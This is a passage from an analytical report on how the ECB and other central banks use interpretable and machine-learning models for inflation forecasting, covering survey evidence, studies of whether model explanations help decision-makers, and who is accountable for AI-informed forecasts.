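Interpretable models also help central banks build scenarios. After the war in the Middle East began, ECB staff used ECB-BASE to simulate an adverse and a severe scenario for the March 2026 projections. *Still fit for purpose?* (Ciccarelli and Kornprobst, 2026) explains that staff strengthened the model's responses in the worse scenarios. Linear models underestimate how much of a large energy shock firms pass on. In a linear model, a 10% rise in energy and food prices raises core prices by 0.09%, compared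 with 0.12–0.22% in a nonlinear one, depending on the state of the economy. Staff could strengthen this response and defend the change because it corresponds to identifiable equations in ECB-BASE, whereas a random forest spreads it over thousands of splits.

The scenarios do not show what a different interest rate would do, because the simulations kept monetary and fiscal policy as in the baseline (Ciccarelli, 2026, *Central Banking economic modelling for forecasting and policy analysis*). The core models can estimate that effect in separate exercises. The same presentation lists "limited economic interpretability" and being "weak for policy counterfactuals" as weaknesses of machine learning, the same two losses this report began with.

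The ECB's model is readable, but it still missed part of the inflation surge when staff reran their December 2021 projections with the energy prices, interest rates and exchange rates that actually followed. Staff could trace the shortfall to specific relations in the model, because firms had passed on higher costs more aggressively than in the past and wages had caught up unusually fast. They have since re-estimated ECB-BASE to capture the effect of energy on other prices, and NAWM II now has a separate channel for oil prices. Retraining a random forest on the same data would also improve its fit, but it would not show staff which assumption had failed.

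Machine learning is entering the core models as a way to solve them. Structural models with many kinds of household are very hard to solve, but neural networks can approximate the solution. The economic assumptions stay in equations that an economist can read, and staff can check how closely the network satisfies those equations.

### Beyond the ECB

Surveys suggest that the ECB's arrangement is common, although they rarely separate forecasting from other uses of artificial intelligence (AI). *Central banks complement traditional models with AI* reports a 2026 survey of 31 central banks by the trade publication Central Banking. Time-series and semi-structural models were still the usual choices for forecasting, but most economics departments now use machine learning or AI alongside their traditional tools. In Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report*, respondents rated AI's impact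 on their work at three out of five on average, nearly 50% higher than in 2023.

*Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks* (Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports an older and larger survey, conducted in 60 jurisdictions in autumn 2024. Only about a quarter of them had AI in full production, so much of this activity was experimental. Economic modelling and text sentiment analysis made up roughly a third of the reported uses, but respondents expected AI to have a milder effect on monetary policy than on statistics, research or cyber security. Nearly nine in ten already used generative AI, mainly to write text and code, so a bank can count as an AI user without producing any machine-learning forecasts.

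finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks* describes another survey, in which over 60% of central banks said that AI did not yet support their core operations. The survey also asked which currencies the banks hold, so many respondents probably manage reserves and know little about forecasting.

The Bank of England documents the models behind its policy analysis in a series of Macro Technical Papers, and outside experts discuss them at public forums, according to the Bank's *The second Macro Modelling for Monetary Policy Forum*. The boosted-tree model of British inflation by Buckmann and colleagues appeared instead as a staff working paper, a series for research in progress. Buckmann and colleagues presented it at the ECB and at the Bank, so policymakers may well know about it. But a working paper and presentations are much weaker evidence of use than the ECB's statement that its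 forest is part of the policy toolkit.

Similar caution applies to the Federal Reserve, where both examples are research. Ciccarelli cites a 2026 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco on inflation forecasts by generative AI, and Araujo and colleagues mention a study that extracts numbers from the discussions of the Fed's rate-setting committee. The Czech National Bank has tested language models, and one of its economists has built a quantile forest for Czech inflation, but these also have no documented use in a rate decision.

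Statistics offices are also interested in such forecasts. Inès Moutachaker, one of the three economists who developed the ECB's forest, works at INSEE, the French statistics office. INSEE published the research in its own series as Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes (2024), and the abstract recommends density forecasts to national statistics institutes as well as central banks. This too is a research paper, and it does not show that INSEE uses the forest in its official forecasts.

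If "use" means a documented role in preparing decisions, the claim that policymakers seldom use machine-learning forecasts is therefore out of date for the ECB, though probably still true of most other central banks. The ECB still does not use a black-box model to produce its main projection.

### Whether explanations help the people who receive them

A correct explanation can still mislead. *Interpreting Interpretability* by Kaur and co-authors (2020), the study of data scientists mentioned earlier, observed 11 of them using two interpretability tools and surveyed 197. One tool calculated Shapley values and the other displayed additive models. Although the participants worked with models professionally, many trusted the output too readily, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. A rate-setter who sees a bar chart of contributions is less likely to know that the bars start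 from a reference value, or that they do not show what would happen if wages slowed.

Simpler models do not fully solve the problem. In experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had 3,800 participants estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who saw the workings of a model with few inputs could better predict its output but did not follow its advice more closely. Seeing the workings also made people worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process.

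Explanations can also persuade people to accept bad advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people an AI assistant about as accurate as they were. The assistant improved their results, but adding explanations brought no further gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the assistant's recommendations, whether right or wrong.

A later study, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023), is more encouraging. In it, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced blind reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze unaided.

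None of these experiments involved economists or inflation forecasts, and a committee with weeks to prepare differs from an online volunteer. Still, the maze result suggests that a central bank should look for explanations its staff can check. Nobody can tell by eye whether wages added 0.3 points to a forecast, but staff can rerun the model with wage growth at its average. An economist can also check a list of the past episodes that the forecast relies on, because she knows what happened in, say, 1979.

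ECB staff have considered which explanations different users need, although for statistical production rather than forecasting. *Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production systems* uses two cases, the search for errors in a securities database and the choice of quality checks for banking data. Data scientists need to find spurious correlations, so feature-by-feature explanations suit them. Subject experts need the reasons for a particular result in less technical terms. Senior decision-makers need to know how often the system makes errors and what the consequences would be.

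The same paper recommends introducing a new model alongside the existing process so that experts can compare the two. The ECB did something similar when it added the forest to its toolkit. The paper also observes that experts trust a system more when its criteria partly match what they already believe. This is also a reason for caution, because an explanation based on wages will seem plausible to anyone already worried about wages, even if the model is wrong about them.

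A central bank could test with little effort whether an explanation helps staff find errors in a forecast. It could plant an error in an old forecast, such as an energy price series with the wrong sign, give the explanation to half of its staff and compare how often each half finds the error.

### Who answers for the forecast

The Governing Council is accountable for the ECB's interest rates and the Monetary Policy Committee for the Bank of England's, and this accountability to parliament does not extend to a random forest or its programmers. The two banks differ in who is responsible for the forecasts behind those decisions. In the euro area, staff publish the projections, and a Council member can openly doubt them. In Britain, according to Ben Bernanke's 2024 review for the Bank of England, staff write a first draft, work on it with committee members and submit it to the committee for approval.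 Because they approve the forecast, British committee members have more reason than Council members to ask how each part of it was produced.

Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, argues that human control over the final vote is not enough, because models shape the evidence that the voters see. When AI has mattered to an analysis, she wants the institution to be able to reconstruct:

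- what the system produced
- who reviewed it, and what limitations they found
- whether anyone questioned or overrode the result
- who took responsibility for using it

She does not ask central banks to publish every model or technical output. It would also make sense to apply her standard to human judgement, which changes forecasts at least as much.

In 2025, when the forest pointed to higher inflation than the ECB's projection, staff may have seen the signal and discounted it, or the signal may have become clear only after they had finished the projection. Arce and colleagues do not say which. Outsiders can therefore judge the model's accuracy but cannot tell how anyone responded to its forecasts.

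Reconstructing a forest's forecast takes more record-keeping than reconstructing a short equation's. The bank must keep the trained trees, the explanation that staff gave the committee, and the data as they stood on the day, including figures that statistics offices later revised. Retraining can change the explanation of the same month, as it did for the Deep-π* model of US trend inflation, and the ECB's statistical staff also point out this risk. The committee should therefore be able to find the explanation it acted on.

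Many central banks have only begun to write rules for using AI. In the survey by Araujo and colleagues, about a third of respondents had a policy, and only 5% had published it. Three-quarters restricted which AI tools their staff could use, mostly to protect confidential data. Respondents described documenting data sources and versions, requiring explanations, having people review outputs and auditing systems regularly. Some also had plans to keep staff from losing skills by relying too much on AI. But individual business areas ran about two-thirds of the projects, so a forecasting team may largely set its own standards.

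The Bank for International Settlements' *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* includes economic forecasting among the uses of AI that need risk management. However, general rules on privacy and cyber security will not help detect a forecast that is wrong for an unnoticed reason.

Reviewing forecasts after the event is more likely to catch it. Bernanke recommended that Bank of England staff highlight large forecast errors and their sources, and regularly evaluate the models that may have contributed. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) is part of its response. Staff can review a random forest in the same way, but the sources of its errors are harder to identify. They can measure how far the forecast missed and which indicators moved it. They need an account of the economy from outside the model to say whether it missed because of a new kind of shock or because past associations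 had broken down.
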